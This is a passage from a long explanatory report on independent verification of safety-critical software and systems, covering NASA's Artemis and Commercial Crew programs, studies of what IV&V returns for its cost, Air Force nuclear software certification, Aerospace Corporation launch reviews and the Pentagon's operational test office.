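| Orion capsule | Lockheed Martin, near Denver | Lockheed Martin's own emulator |
| Ground systems | The ground program, at Kennedy | A simulation of the system that controls the launch sequence |

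The models of the rocket's flight computers are accurate enough to run the real flight software unchanged. Engineers can start a simulated countdown or flight, corrupt a message or make a sensor fail, then pause the simulation and examine how each program's software responds, which would be difficult or impossible with real hardware. Ordinary testing includes only a limited set of failures, so the simulations also cover cases that developers often leave out. Fairmont's test team concentrates on failures that involve several Artemis systems, since reading one system's code gives weak evidence about how it will behave with another.

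ARRISTOTLE has weaknesses of its own. The organizations that develop Orion and most of the rocket also supplied the models of them, so a developer's mistaken assumption could also be in the simulation. Its model of the upper stage is basic and cannot expose most faults in United Launch Alliance's actual software. Because the simulation contains no physical computers or wiring, it did not provide the integrated hardware testing that the safety panel had asked for.

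### What Fairmont has found on Artemis

Public records describe very few of the defects found on Artemis. NASA reports that Fairmont's simulation of the SLS core stage exposed defects in the software that connects the flight computer's hardware to the programs running on it, and that nobody would have found them without this independent test. NASA does not say what the defects were or how serious they were. They were within the rocket, not between it and another program's system.

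Whitman and Starn explain in detail how ARRISTOTLE works but report no specific integration defect that it found. NASA's profile of Newell credits him with identifying more than 70 issues with "clear mission impact", at first in Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, and later in the Space Reactor-1 Freedom spacecraft. The profile does not give the number that involved more than one supplier. Without defect counts like those published for the Shuttle, outsiders cannot tell how well the combined simulation works.

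A cross-program analysis published in April 2026 gives some indirect support for Fairmont's decision to concentrate on interactions. NASA staff used generative AI to extract every hazard involving software from a database covering several programs, including Orion, SLS and Gateway. NASA reports that the same kinds of hazard recurred across programs and often crossed the boundaries between systems. They included commands sent at the wrong time, invalid data, and identical faults in backup computers that run the same software. These hazards are things that could go wrong, not defects that someone has found.

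About 100 people at Fairmont work on Artemis, in teams that each follow a different program. Whitman and Starn report that before the first Artemis flight, one team's "high risk" could mean something different from another's, which made it hard to give NASA a consistent account of the whole mission. In 2019 the teams paused their analysis to discuss a common approach. They later adopted the shared scoring method and began recording their claims and evidence for all the programs in a single structure. They plan together every three months and can move people to wherever the remaining risk is highest.

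### Commercial Crew: checking a design that NASA does not own

NASA directs the development of the Artemis rocket and capsule, and it can require their builders to share information. It has less control over the Commercial Crew Program, which takes astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing and SpaceX own their spacecraft, and NASA buys flights from them. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX.

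In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule flew to orbit without a crew but never reached the International Space Station. It had set its clock from the rocket's before the rocket had the correct time, so it performed the wrong maneuvers. Engineers then found and corrected a second software error that could have made the service module hit the capsule after the two separated for the return to Earth.

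The clock error was an integration defect. United Launch Alliance's Atlas V rocket sets the correct launch time only when the final countdown begins, and Boeing's software read the clock too early. Testing Boeing's software with a realistic simulation of the countdown could have exposed the defect. A joint NASA and Boeing team recommended corrective actions, including end-to-end tests with emulators similar enough to the real flight system to reveal such problems.

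NASA has not published the terms of Fairmont's access to Boeing's software, so it is unclear how much the facility could examine before the flight. In the facility's list of past projects, Commercial Crew has the status "Complete (IA)", as does the 1998 Mars program. Several large government-run programs, including the Space Shuttle, are listed only as "Complete". If "IA" means independent assessment, Fairmont gave Commercial Crew a more limited review than it gave those programs.

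The manager of Commercial Crew said in 2020 that NASA perhaps had too few people embedded in Boeing's software process, according to WMFE's *NASA Completes Investigations Into Boeing's Failed Starliner Mission*.

After the flight, NASA promised to place staff with Boeing's software team, carry out more software audits and take a larger part in the board that approved software changes. It also promised to re-examine hazards at the interfaces between systems and improve its own independent verification. These steps gave NASA a closer view of Boeing's work, but NASA did not specify in its announcement what additional code, documents or test results Fairmont would receive. Fairmont worked on Starliner's second test flight in 2022.

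Access also depends on whether NASA uses the rights it has. In June 2026, the NASA Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that NASA had not used its limited contractual right to data from Boeing's flight simulator, and so had not fully analyzed failures in the simulations. The office also found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of its long experience and its use of components that had flown before. Fairmont's ranking method would be vulnerable to the same mistake, since it assigns less checking to developers whose practices seem sound.

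On Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, several thrusters failed near the station, and NASA brought the capsule home without its crew. Aerospace America reported that investigators partly blamed a "limited touch" approach to managing the contract, which had left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft. The thruster failures were hardware problems, so they are not direct evidence about software verification, but the lack of access that the investigators described would limit software checkers too.

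### Fixed-price contracts and oversight

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum whatever its costs. Extra tests and requests for documents can therefore reduce its profit, unless NASA specified them at the start or pays for them separately. This may work well for an established product, but when a spacecraft is still in development, neither side can know in advance everything that will need checking.

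The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel made a similar criticism in its annual report for 2025. It concluded that NASA had used fixed-price contracts too early in the development of Commercial Crew and the Artemis lunar landers. This had blurred the division of responsibility and reduced NASA's ability to oversee the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk, and LEO* (2026). The panel also found that the type of contract had directly influenced engineering staffing and the approach to verification. On Starliner, it thought a "services contract" culture had at times conflicted with NASA's responsibility for the crew's safety. It noted that the program had lacked a full ground simulator for testing Starliner's hardware and software together.

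SpaceX had the same type of contract, obtained NASA's certification in 2020 and has since completed 12 crewed missions, so fixed-price contracts evidently do not prevent a company from building a safe spacecraft. The panel's argument is stronger as a point about oversight, because when a supplier has problems, NASA may have too little access to recognize them in time.

The panel recommended that NASA write contracts that give it technical insight in proportion to its responsibility for risk. Isaacman said NASA would reconsider when to build spacecraft, when to buy them and when to buy services, and linked this to moving contractor jobs into the civil service. More staff would help NASA use the access it has, but they could not examine software that a contract lets the supplier withhold.

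The same limit could affect Fairmont's work on the lunar landers. NASA requires independent verification of them, and Whitman and Starn wrote that Fairmont wanted to add them to its combined simulation "where possible". To do that, its engineers would need the landers' manufacturers to supply working copies of the software or accurate emulators.

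## Attempts to measure whether independent verification pays

Defect counts alone cannot show whether independent checkers are worth their cost, because the developers might have found the same defects themselves. A direct test would be to build the same system twice, once with checkers and once without, but critical systems are so expensive that hardly anyone does this. Researchers have instead compared similar projects, run small experiments or analyzed the checkers' own records.

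Checkers also influence the projects they check. *Verification and Validation*, an editorial primer written before a workshop planned for 1998, describes their effectiveness as hard to measure because of a "Hawthorne" effect, in which people work differently when they know someone is watching. Defect counts may understate the benefit because they leave out errors that developers avoid for this reason.

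### Satellite software at Goddard

Around 1980 the Software Engineering Laboratory, a research group at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, tried independent checking on two projects that wrote ground software for satellite operations. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared them with two similar projects that had gone into operation more than a year earlier and had not been independently checked. Page worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, the contractor that wrote the software. A typical project of this kind produced about 57,000 lines of new code and took eight staff-years.

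The checkers verified the requirements and design, ran their own system tests, and reported problems without correcting them. They came from another part of the same company, so the arrangement was close to the internal form of independent verification. Their work added 16 to 18 percent to the development effort.

Page defined seven measures of success, and the checked projects clearly met only one. Requirements errors, as a share of all recorded errors, fell by 84 to 90 percent. The laboratory recorded errors only from the start of coding, so the checkers had probably helped to clear up most of the requirements problems before then. Other measures improved little or got worse:

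| Measure | Two earlier projects | Two projects with checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Share of design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Months of operation covered by the data | 25 and 14 | 5 and 6 |

The figures for design errors involving several components come closest in this research to measuring integration defects. Page noted that such errors often concern interfaces, and had hoped that checkers would halve their share. But a single contractor wrote the software, so the figures provide little evidence about misunderstandings between companies.

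In operation, both checked projects had more errors than the average of 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand lines for this kind of software. Together they also took 85 percent more staff-months per thousand lines than the earlier pair, partly because the earlier pair had taken unusually few. Developing the checked projects took 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, compared with an average of 1.7. Adding the checkers' time brings the total to about 2.6, roughly 50 percent above average.

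Page blamed the lower productivity partly on dealing with the checkers and partly on other problems. It was the laboratory's first attempt at the method, and Page acknowledged many mistakes. He predicted that checking would pay for itself on projects of 10 to 12 staff-years, or on flight software projects of five or six. There were only four projects, and the two that were checked may have been harder to build. The laboratory's later summary, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, limits its negative conclusion to "these cases".

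### Two groups with the same requirements

In the 1990s NASA's Langley Research Center paid for an experiment that came closer to building a system twice. Researchers at Virginia Tech gave two groups the same requirements and assigned independent checkers to one of them. According to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), the group with checkers found errors earlier and took significantly less time to remove them. Its finished product also did substantially better when tested for correct operation.

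Arthur and Nance report that the checked group found errors one phase earlier, for example during design instead of coding, and spent half as much effort removing them. It also produced better documentation, because the checkers noted problems and insisted that the developers deal with them. Arthur was not a neutral reviewer of this evidence, having written the experiment's journal article with Gröner, Hayhurst and Holloway (1999).

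The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one checked group and one unchecked group. Better programmers in the checked group could have produced the same results. The researchers reported statistically significant differences, but recording many faults in each group does not make up for having only two groups. An earlier report, *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997), called the university's work a quasi-experiment and a proof of concept for a costlier true experiment. Halving the repair effort saves money overall only if it saves more than the checkers cost.

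### The Shuttle's launch-day software

*A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined software that updated the Shuttle's flight settings on the day of launch. Intermetrics, the company that checked the Shuttle's main flight software, also checked this software. The study used 100 of Intermetrics' issue reports, which described 695 errors in nine components.

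For some components, the checkers received requirements and design documents throughout development. For others they received only some of these, or nothing until there was code to read. This made a large difference to when they found errors:

| Documents received before coding | Components | Errors found before coding | Errors found during coding | Errors found in integration and system testing |
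|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 5 | 149 of 170 (88%) | 21 | 0 |
| Some | 2 | 133 of 448 (30%) | 298 | 17 |
| None | 2 | 0 of 77 (0%) | 76 | 1 |

The pattern is partly inevitable, because checkers cannot find errors in documents they have not received, but it is still useful evidence that access determines how early they can help. It is weaker evidence about the number of errors, because the study did not account for the components' size or complexity. The components without full documentation had also not followed the standard development process, which might itself have caused more errors.

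Neal and colleagues concluded that checking had reduced the software's lifetime cost, but their data cannot establish this. They had no data on repair costs or the severity of errors, and relied on earlier research for the savings. They also took the small number of errors found in final testing as a sign that few remained, but they counted only the errors that Intermetrics reported, not those found by the developers or in operation.

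McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics. The Intermetrics manager who had written many of the issue reports also decided which phase of development each one belonged to.

### Independent verification in Europe

The European Space Agency (ESA) calls this work independent software verification and validation. Its *Independent Software Verification and Validation Handbook* (2023) describes tasks that complement the supplier's own checks. One task in ESA's earlier guide was to examine the developer's tests, because ESA let development teams test their own software. This was cheaper than requiring independent testers, but someone else needed to confirm that the tests were adequate.

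Much of the published data comes from Critical Software, a Portuguese company that sells such checks and helped write the earlier guide. *Independent Test Verification*, by Silva and Lopes, describes the company's reviews of 1,403 test procedures for 11 critical aerospace systems. The reviews took about 2,300 hours and raised 535 issues, of which 117 were major. More than 75 percent of the issues were accepted. Every system had some requirements that were untested and others that were only partly tested, although all the developers had more than ten years' experience with safety-critical software.

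At that rate, a checker finds about ten issues in a 40-hour week, two of them major. The value of this work depends on how dangerous the major issues were, which is unclear because the category included missing information as well as threats to the system, and the customers did not allow the company to publish specific problems. One large system accounted for 333 of the 535 issues. The checkers' practical difficulties included limited documentation and independence rules that prevented technical contact with the people who supplied the tests.

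Silva and Lopes (2012), in *Overview of 10 Years of ISVV Findings in Safety-Critical Systems*, reported more than 3,000 issues from a decade of Critical Software's work, again without technical details. Silva (2017), in *An Empirical Approach to Improve the Quality and Dependability of Critical Systems Engineering*, classified 1,070 defects that independent checkers had found in four space projects after the developers' own checks. Silva worked for Critical Software, which helped fund this research.

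Silva wanted to know why the defects had survived so long, and did not compare the projects with ones that had no independent verification. The European figures are good evidence that experienced developers leave many defects behind, but they do not measure how many of those defects would have caused failures or what those failures would have cost.

### Calculating the return

Supporters of independent verification usually estimate its return from the cost of late repairs when they have no project to compare. NASA's *ROI Example* describes how correcting an error in a finished program can require a new release, a new installation and another round of tests. Analysts count the errors that checkers found early and estimate how much more each would have cost to repair later. They then divide the total saving by the cost of the checking.

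Suppose checkers cost $200,000 and find 20 errors in a system's requirements, each of which costs $1,000 to correct immediately, and that the developers would otherwise have found all 20 during system testing. If a repair during testing costs 40 times as much, the checkers save $39,000 per error, or $780,000 in total, which is $3.90 for every dollar spent on them. If a repair during testing costs only eight times as much, they save $140,000, which is less than they cost. The project breaks even on the checking if a repair during testing costs 11 times as much.

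Published estimates fall on both sides of that point. Neal and colleagues cite figures from two software engineers, Boehm and Wolverton, while Page describes a common rule that the cost roughly doubles with each phase of development:

| Assumption | Cost of repair in system testing, relative to the requirements phase | Saving | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling rule, low end | 4 times | $60,000 | $0.30 |
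| Doubling rule, high end | 8 times | $140,000 | $0.70 |
| Wolverton | 36 times | $700,000 | $3.50 |
| Boehm | 40 times | $780,000 | $3.90 |

Page's data support part of the doubling rule. On the four Goddard projects, the average repair took 2.1 to 2.5 times as much effort during system testing as during coding. Boehm's figures also double between those two stages, while Wolverton's rise about sevenfold. But Boehm and the doubling rule differ mainly over the earlier stages, between requirements and coding, where Boehm has the cost of a repair rising 20-fold and the doubling rule at most fourfold. The Goddard laboratory did not record errors before coding, so its data cannot settle that difference. Errors that stay hidden until late may also be harder to repair for reasons other than late discovery, in which case finding them sooner would save less than the averages suggest.

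The calculation also depends on when someone else would have found the errors. If the developers would have caught half of them just as early, the saving falls by half. If all 20 errors would otherwise have reached operation, where Boehm puts the cost of fixing them at 100 times, the return rises to $9.90 per dollar.

Analysts may also leave out the time developers spend answering the checkers. Page had estimated this at 10 percent of the development effort, but development on the checked projects cost about 30 percent more than average, partly for reasons other than the checkers. Porter and colleagues, who studied code inspections at Lucent Technologies, called it "simplistic" to justify inspections by the cost of late repairs, because that argument ignores schedule delays.

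The essay *Rocket science and big money* examines a claim by NASA's Fairmont facility that its work had produced a "software rework risk reduction benefit of $1.6 Billion" in fiscal 2006, close to 10 percent of NASA's budget. The facility spent $37.5 million in 2013. If its 2006 budget was similar, the claim implies a return of more than $40 per dollar spent. The wording suggests that the benefit was an estimate of rework NASA might otherwise have needed, rather than recorded savings.

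Arthur and Nance cite a more modest estimate from a 1981 study by Radatz, in which checking saved 92 to 180 percent of its cost when it started with the requirements, and 20 to 28 percent when it started at coding. Even with an early start, checking could cost slightly more than it saved.

### Average projects and rare disasters

There is fairly good evidence that, on an average project, checkers who start early and receive the documents find requirements problems sooner. Whether this saves money is much less clear. In the Virginia Tech experiment, checking greatly reduced repair effort, but the two Goddard projects that were checked cost more and had no fewer errors in operation. The Goddard result is probably the better guide for small projects where failure has limited consequences, because it included the cost of the checkers, but two projects are too few to settle the question.

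The studies provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophic defects, whether they found no benefit, as Goddard's did, or a large one, as Virginia Tech's did. Suppose one project in 100 loses its spacecraft to a software error, and independent checking halves that risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need roughly 4,700 projects with independent checking and as many without.

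Independent verification could still justify its cost. Reducing the risk of losing a $1 billion spacecraft from 1 percent to half a percent is worth $5 million on average, before counting any lives. NASA's 2026 analysis of software hazards found many that engineers had rated as unlikely but catastrophic if they happened.

For defects like these, the best evidence comes from individual cases, such as the severe errors Intermetrics found in the Shuttle's flight software, though other tests might have caught some of them before launch.

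## Nuclear weapon software and military launches: reviewers whose approval is required

NASA's checkers can recommend that a mission not proceed, but the project's managers decide. Independent findings have more formal weight in two US military programs. Before the Air Force uses software that can arm or launch a nuclear weapon, its Safety Center must certify the software, relying partly on analysis by an organization separate from the developer. For launches of military satellites, the non-profit Aerospace Corporation tells the commander in charge whether the rocket is ready.

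### Software that can arm a nuclear weapon

The Air Force calls its method Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual amended in 2022. They center on "critical signals", which include the commands that authorize, arm, launch or release a weapon and the command that makes it safe again.

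Software must undergo the analysis if it can start, alter or validate a critical signal. Software that shares unprotected memory with such a program must also undergo it, since a fault in one could corrupt the other. The analysis also covers software that protects a weapon without human involvement. A component that only relays an encrypted signal is exempt because it cannot read the signal or meaningfully change it.

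A less demanding review covers software such as programs that pass on targeting data. It also requires an independent organization, but the reviewers do not look for sabotage. If a change elsewhere in the system is unlikely to affect nuclear functions, the developer can usually run the tests itself.

Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed tools for this work, illustrates the difficulty of the analysis with a missile launch. An ordinary test can show that a missile launches after it receives the correct codes, but the analysts have to show that it cannot be launched without them. Engineers usually call such requirements untestable, because a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to try.

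The analysts must therefore examine the source code as well as the developer's documents. They write their own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions, and get most of their tools from the original suppliers instead of the developer. They run the final checks on the hardware the weapon will use, or on an equivalent simulation. Finally, they compile the program themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version the developer delivered. A mismatch could reveal code that someone added after the analysts read the source.

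There is little public documentation of how cross-check analysis began. PPI's *USAF Standards*, a list of older standards, includes Air Force Regulation 122-9, on certifying nuclear weapon "software and firmware". A later U.S. Air Force instruction made the service's safety agency responsible for certifying hardware, software and procedures. Neither document identifies the missile program that first used the method.

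### Keeping the tests from the developer

The program office that manages the weapon chooses the analysts, but the Safety Center must agree that they are independent. The analysts cannot belong to the same company as the developer. Two government organizations can count as independent of each other, as the Navy's two laboratories did on Trident, but only if they have no common manager below the head of a major command or agency.

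The manual requires the nuclear analysts to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but not of the program office. The Shuttle's checkers had the same weakness, though the nuclear analysts send their final report directly to the Safety Center.

The analysts also have to keep their methods secret. They sign nondisclosure agreements and may not show the developer their plans or procedures. When they report an error, they must not reveal which test found it. An analyst who leaves cannot join the developer's team on the same program for three years, or for the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer.

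This makes sense if a developer's employee might be a saboteur, who could write code to pass any test they knew about. But it reduces the regular exchange between checkers and developers that the National Research Council committee valued most.

### From an error report to a certificate

The Safety Center approves the analysts' plan before they begin. When the analysts find an error in the version submitted for certification, they send a report to the program office and may also send it to the Safety Center. If the error looks like sabotage, they must report it directly to the center. The center, or someone it appoints, decides whether each error affects safety, and the developer must correct or mitigate those that do. Programs that cannot meet one of the manual's requirements can apply for a deviation.

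The manual does not allow the Air Force to certify the components of nuclear critical software one at a time. Two components may each be safe alone but unsafe on the same processor, and individual certificates would not cover their interactions. Of the rules discussed so far, this one addresses integration defects most clearly.

When a developer changes certified software that requires cross-check analysis, the analysts must examine every component that connects to it. For new software, they should request the code on the other side of an interface only if they recognize a possible effect on safety, which may be hard to recognize without seeing that code.

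These rules slow down software updates. The Air Force prohibits continuous delivery of nuclear critical software, in which developers would release small changes as soon as automated tests pass, because it would bypass the independent analysts. A program can use continuous delivery for less critical software that sends no data or commands to the nuclear critical software.

The Safety Center also brought together more than 80 government and industry specialists for three days to rewrite the manual. The head of its weapons safety division told them that his team would help systems reach the military "without slowing you down", according to Segura in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*.

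Outsiders can read the rules in detail but see almost no results. The Air Force has good reasons not to publish weaknesses in nuclear weapons, but without results outsiders can't tell how many dangerous errors the analysts catch, or whether the program offices could have found them for less money.

### The Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit, federally funded research center that works for the government under long-term sponsorship and may not compete with industry for the work it reviews. The government created it in 1960 to advise on military space systems. Its first launch reviews were for Project Mercury, NASA's first program to put people in space, after the program's Atlas rocket had failed twice.

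Much of the public information about its methods comes from *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson, Vice President, Space Launch Operations* (Johnson, 2003), which one of its own vice presidents gave to Congress after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia. Johnson said the government requires the company to be free of conflicts of interest. It does not manufacture products or compete with industry for government contracts, and it has no profit motive to favor one design over another.

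In return, it has access to all the contractors' proprietary data. Rival rocket companies would be reluctant to show their designs to each other, or to a reviewer that might bid against them. A reviewer that doesn't compete with them can see all the designs and apply what it learns on one program to the next. Few other organizations could examine both sides of an interface between two competitors' products.

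The rules don't remove every conflict. In 2003 the company recruited more than two-thirds of its technical staff from industry, so some reviewers may have shared the assumptions of the engineers they were checking. It also helped the government write specifications and evaluate bids, so it might later have to review a rocket against a specification containing its own mistake. According to *Launch and Reentry Safety*, The Aerospace Corporation also offers tailored launch reviews to other customers. This could create a conflict if one of those customers also launches military satellites.

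The company is financially independent of the rocket companies, but it depends heavily on one sponsor, the organization that wants the satellites in orbit. Its main work in 2003 was for the Air Force, and much of its launch work is now for the Space Force.

### How a launch review works

A full review runs from a rocket's requirements through its flight. According to Johnson, the company's engineers examine thousands of components, procedures and test reports. They work at the factories and launch sites, and run their own computer models to check the contractors' results. After a launch, they process the flight data themselves and use it to prepare for the next one.

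Those who want to launch have to show that the rocket is fit to fly, so the reviewers don't have to prove that a suspicious reading would cause a failure. When the evidence is incomplete, an unexplained problem counts against launching.

Since the late 1970s, the company has sent the Air Force a letter on the rocket's readiness before each launch. The company's president first hears the findings of its own engineers and those of a second independent team, which reports to the Air Force commander. At the final readiness meeting, the commander asks the president to agree to proceed. But the commander makes the decision and could legally launch even if the president disagreed.

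The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, adds its own team. Crosslink, The Aerospace Corporation's magazine, reports that this team concentrates on departures from the rocket's approved design, such as parts that do not meet specifications.

### Launch records with and without review

The strongest published case for these reviews compares launches before and after 1999. Six US launches failed in 1998 and 1999, three government and three commercial, according to TerraDaily's *Air Force Wants Complete Launch Procedure Review*. The government failures all involved the Titan IV, the Air Force's largest rocket, and cost nearly $3 billion. Getsy reported for the Air Force's news service that engineering and workmanship problems had contributed to all three.

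Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led an inquiry known as the Broad Area Review. By Johnson's account, it blamed a lack of disciplined engineering and found that the government had made the problem worse by dismantling its oversight too early. The Air Force then strengthened its launch reviews. *Launch Verification Efficiencies* (Gujral, Kendall and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 the program, now under the Space Force, had completed 78 successful launches in a row, and credits the review process. Three of its four authors worked for The Aerospace Corporation and the fourth for the Space Force.

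The streak is probably too long to be luck. About 93.6 percent of US launches succeeded in the 1990s, and at that rate a run of 78 successes would happen less than 1 percent of the time. This shows that launches became more reliable, but not why. The Air Force also moved to new rockets, and the manufacturers made their own improvements after the failures. Engineers also correct defects as a rocket design is flown more, which The Aerospace Corporation takes into account in its own reliability forecasts.

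Comparing rockets within a single decade does not settle the question either. Chang (2001), in *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability*, a study by The Aerospace Corporation, gives these figures for 1990 to 1999:

| Rocket family | Launches | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 85 | 4 | 95.3% |
| Atlas | 63 | 3 | 95.2% |
| Titan | 38 | 5 | 86.8% |
| Pegasus | 28 | 4 | 85.7% |
| Athena | 6 | 2 | 66.7% |

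Chang does not separate the launches that had an independent review from those that did not, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of review. The early failures of Pegasus and Athena, both new commercial rockets, could be due to their newness rather than too little review. New rockets often fail, as the government's own did in the 1950s. Titan had a long history of government review and still did much worse than Delta and Atlas, which carried both government and commercial satellites.

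Space Capital (2018), an investment firm that supports commercial launch, reported that the private medium and heavy rockets then in operation had succeeded 99 percent of the time, and called them more reliable than government-funded ones. That figure leaves out rockets that failed and disappeared from the market. The private group also includes SpaceX's Falcon 9, which The Aerospace Corporation has reviewed, so the comparison does not separate reviewed rockets from unreviewed ones.

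Individual launches offer more detail, but it is easy to pick ones that support a particular conclusion. Slides published by The Aerospace Corporation (2026) contrast a commercial launch that lost 20 Starlink satellites with a military launch that put 21 satellites into orbit after a government review team noticed a serious lifting problem. Catching the problem may well have saved the military mission, but the slides do not show that a similar team would have prevented the Starlink loss.

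### Less review for commercial launches

The Space Force now buys launches from several companies and varies the amount of review. It expects about 85 launches from 2025 to 2029, compared with 40 in the previous five years. GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) describes two groups of contracts. Lane 2 is for about 54 launches of the most critical satellites, and Lane 1 is for about 31 launches that can tolerate more risk:

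| Contract group | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Lane 1, tier 0 | Public safety only |
| Lane 1, tier 1 | A limited amount of the company's data and processes |
| Lane 1, tier 2 | Selected data and processes |
| Lane 1, tier 3 | Data and processes, with independent verification of identified risks |
| Lane 2 | All of this in depth, with full independent verification |

More than a third of the planned launches could therefore fly without full independent verification. This is reasonable for satellites whose loss the military can tolerate. If the Space Force publishes the results by tier, they will also provide better evidence about the value of review, although the comparison will be imperfect because the more critical satellites will tend to fly on rockets with longer flight records.

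The Aerospace Corporation is also doing less independent verification on rockets with a good record. Gujral and colleagues describe suspending some verification tasks and reducing others, under "continuous pressure on resources". The company watches commercial flights of the same rockets for problems that might affect military launches. According to the company's *Keeping Pace with a Rapidly Evolving Launch Landscape*, it has automated much of its routine analysis and is putting more effort into new designs, where changes are easier to make. The latest contracts require launch companies to give the government continuous digital access to their data.

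The full process can take years. By the time Falcon 9 launched its first GPS satellite for the Air Force in December 2018, The Aerospace Corporation had worked with SpaceX for six years, according to its *Mission Success of Falcon 9 GPS III SVO1 Launch* (2018). SpaceX was also developing and flying the rocket during that time, so the six years don't measure delay. The expense is even harder to judge, because decades of engineering data exist on ways of preventing failures but very little on what they cost, as Burgess notes in *Cost of Mission Assurance for Space Programs*.

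### Does the power to withhold approval matter more than distance?

These two arrangements could suggest that checkers need the power to stop a project more than they need distance from its developers. The Aerospace Corporation's engineers work in contractors' factories and share offices with Air Force staff, yet the commander must hear their conclusion before a launch. The Shuttle's checkers were also outside the developers' companies, but they nearly lost their contract.

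But approval power did not prevent the Titan IV failures, which happened after the Aerospace Corporation had been writing readiness letters for about 20 years. The Broad Area Review criticized the government for cutting the engineering support behind its oversight. A signature gives little assurance if too few engineers have examined the rocket. The Shuttle's checkers found twelve severe errors even though they had no power to stop a flight.

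The power to withhold approval seems to matter most after someone has found a problem, because it makes the problem hard for a manager to ignore. Distance from the developers matters more for finding certain problems. It is essential against sabotage, and no right of refusal could replace it. A reviewer looking for ordinary mistakes can probably work closely with the developers if it has its own models, staff and budget.

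When a reviewer's approval is required, everyone also has a reason to want the reviewer to be accommodating. One of The Aerospace Corporation's directors describes the company's role as "being an enabler, not a gatekeeper". This may just mean that it tries to solve problems early, but a reviewer whose only major customer wants more launches could find it hard to object.

The best test would be a record of the times a reviewer refused to approve and what happened next. Johnson told Congress how his company handles dissenting opinions but did not describe a launch the company had refused to support. The Air Force's manual explains how the Safety Center can withhold a certificate but gives no example of a certificate being withheld.

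## The Pentagon's operational test office: independence set by law and reduced by order

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon by law in 1983, and only Congress can abolish it. The post therefore has a firmer basis than the Air Force's nuclear reviewers, whose authority comes from a manual that the Air Force can rewrite. The Director oversees operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a new weapon under realistic combat conditions, across all the armed services. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Director's staff by more than half, which did not require a change in the law.

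Congress created the office in 1983 because the services had fielded weapons without testing them properly. US troops in Vietnam fought with M16 rifles that had known ammunition and jamming problems, according to *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, a Responsible Statecraft article critical of the department. These problems seem to have been partly an integration defect, since a rifle's reliability depends on how it works with its cartridges. The Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had also failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asking Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

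### What the law gives the Director

The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for removing a Director. The Director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. They can see any department record they need and send observers to any operational test.

The Director's reporting line is weaker than it used to be. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the law with its amendments, shows that the Director once reported to the Secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval". Congress deleted that sentence in 1993. The next year it gave the Director the right to communicate views directly to the Secretary and the deputy secretary without anyone's permission.

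For the most expensive programs, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the steps before full production:

1. The Director approves the plan for operational testing in writing, including its funding. Testing cannot start without this.
2. The armed services run the tests. The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
3. The Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
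4. The defense committees in Congress receive exactly the same report as the Secretary, who may attach comments. Only then can the department decide to go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches.

The Director can therefore hold up a program by refusing to approve its test plan, but cannot stop it over poor test results. Once Congress has the report, the Secretary may approve full production whatever the Director found. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, gives the F-35 fighter as an example. The department can also put a weapon into use before the report is ready, in which case the Director submits the report as soon as practicable.

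The office is only partly independent financially. The President's budget must list its funding separately, but each program pays for its own tests. The testers belong to the services and "ultimately answer to the service", as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Responsible Statecraft. William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying in the Biden administration, called the Director's office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly. He doubted that the Air Force's own test center had enough influence to get problems fixed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025).

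A legal right of access doesn't guarantee access either. Since 2008 the law has specifically entitled the Director to the Missile Defense Agency's test records. Yet according to Inside Defense, the office reported that during a 2017 flight test the agency had effectively kept independent cybersecurity experts out of important parts of its main system for intercepting long-range missiles. A weakness in those parts or in their connections to the rest of the system could have gone unnoticed.

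### Testing separately built parts together

An evaluation based only on computer models, simulations or documents does not count as operational testing under the law. This requirement helps find integration defects, which simulations like those NASA uses for Artemis can miss. The weapons must come from the production line, and troops must maintain them using the normal manuals. The office assesses whether a unit can fight with its equipment, while the separate Joint Interoperability Test Command certifies that military systems can work together.

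The Army's new XM7 rifle is a good example of equipment whose parts need to be tested together. It fires a new type of cartridge, has a suppressor, and uses a computerized sight, the XM157, from a different company. In its latest annual report as of August 2025, the test office found that the rifle with this sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

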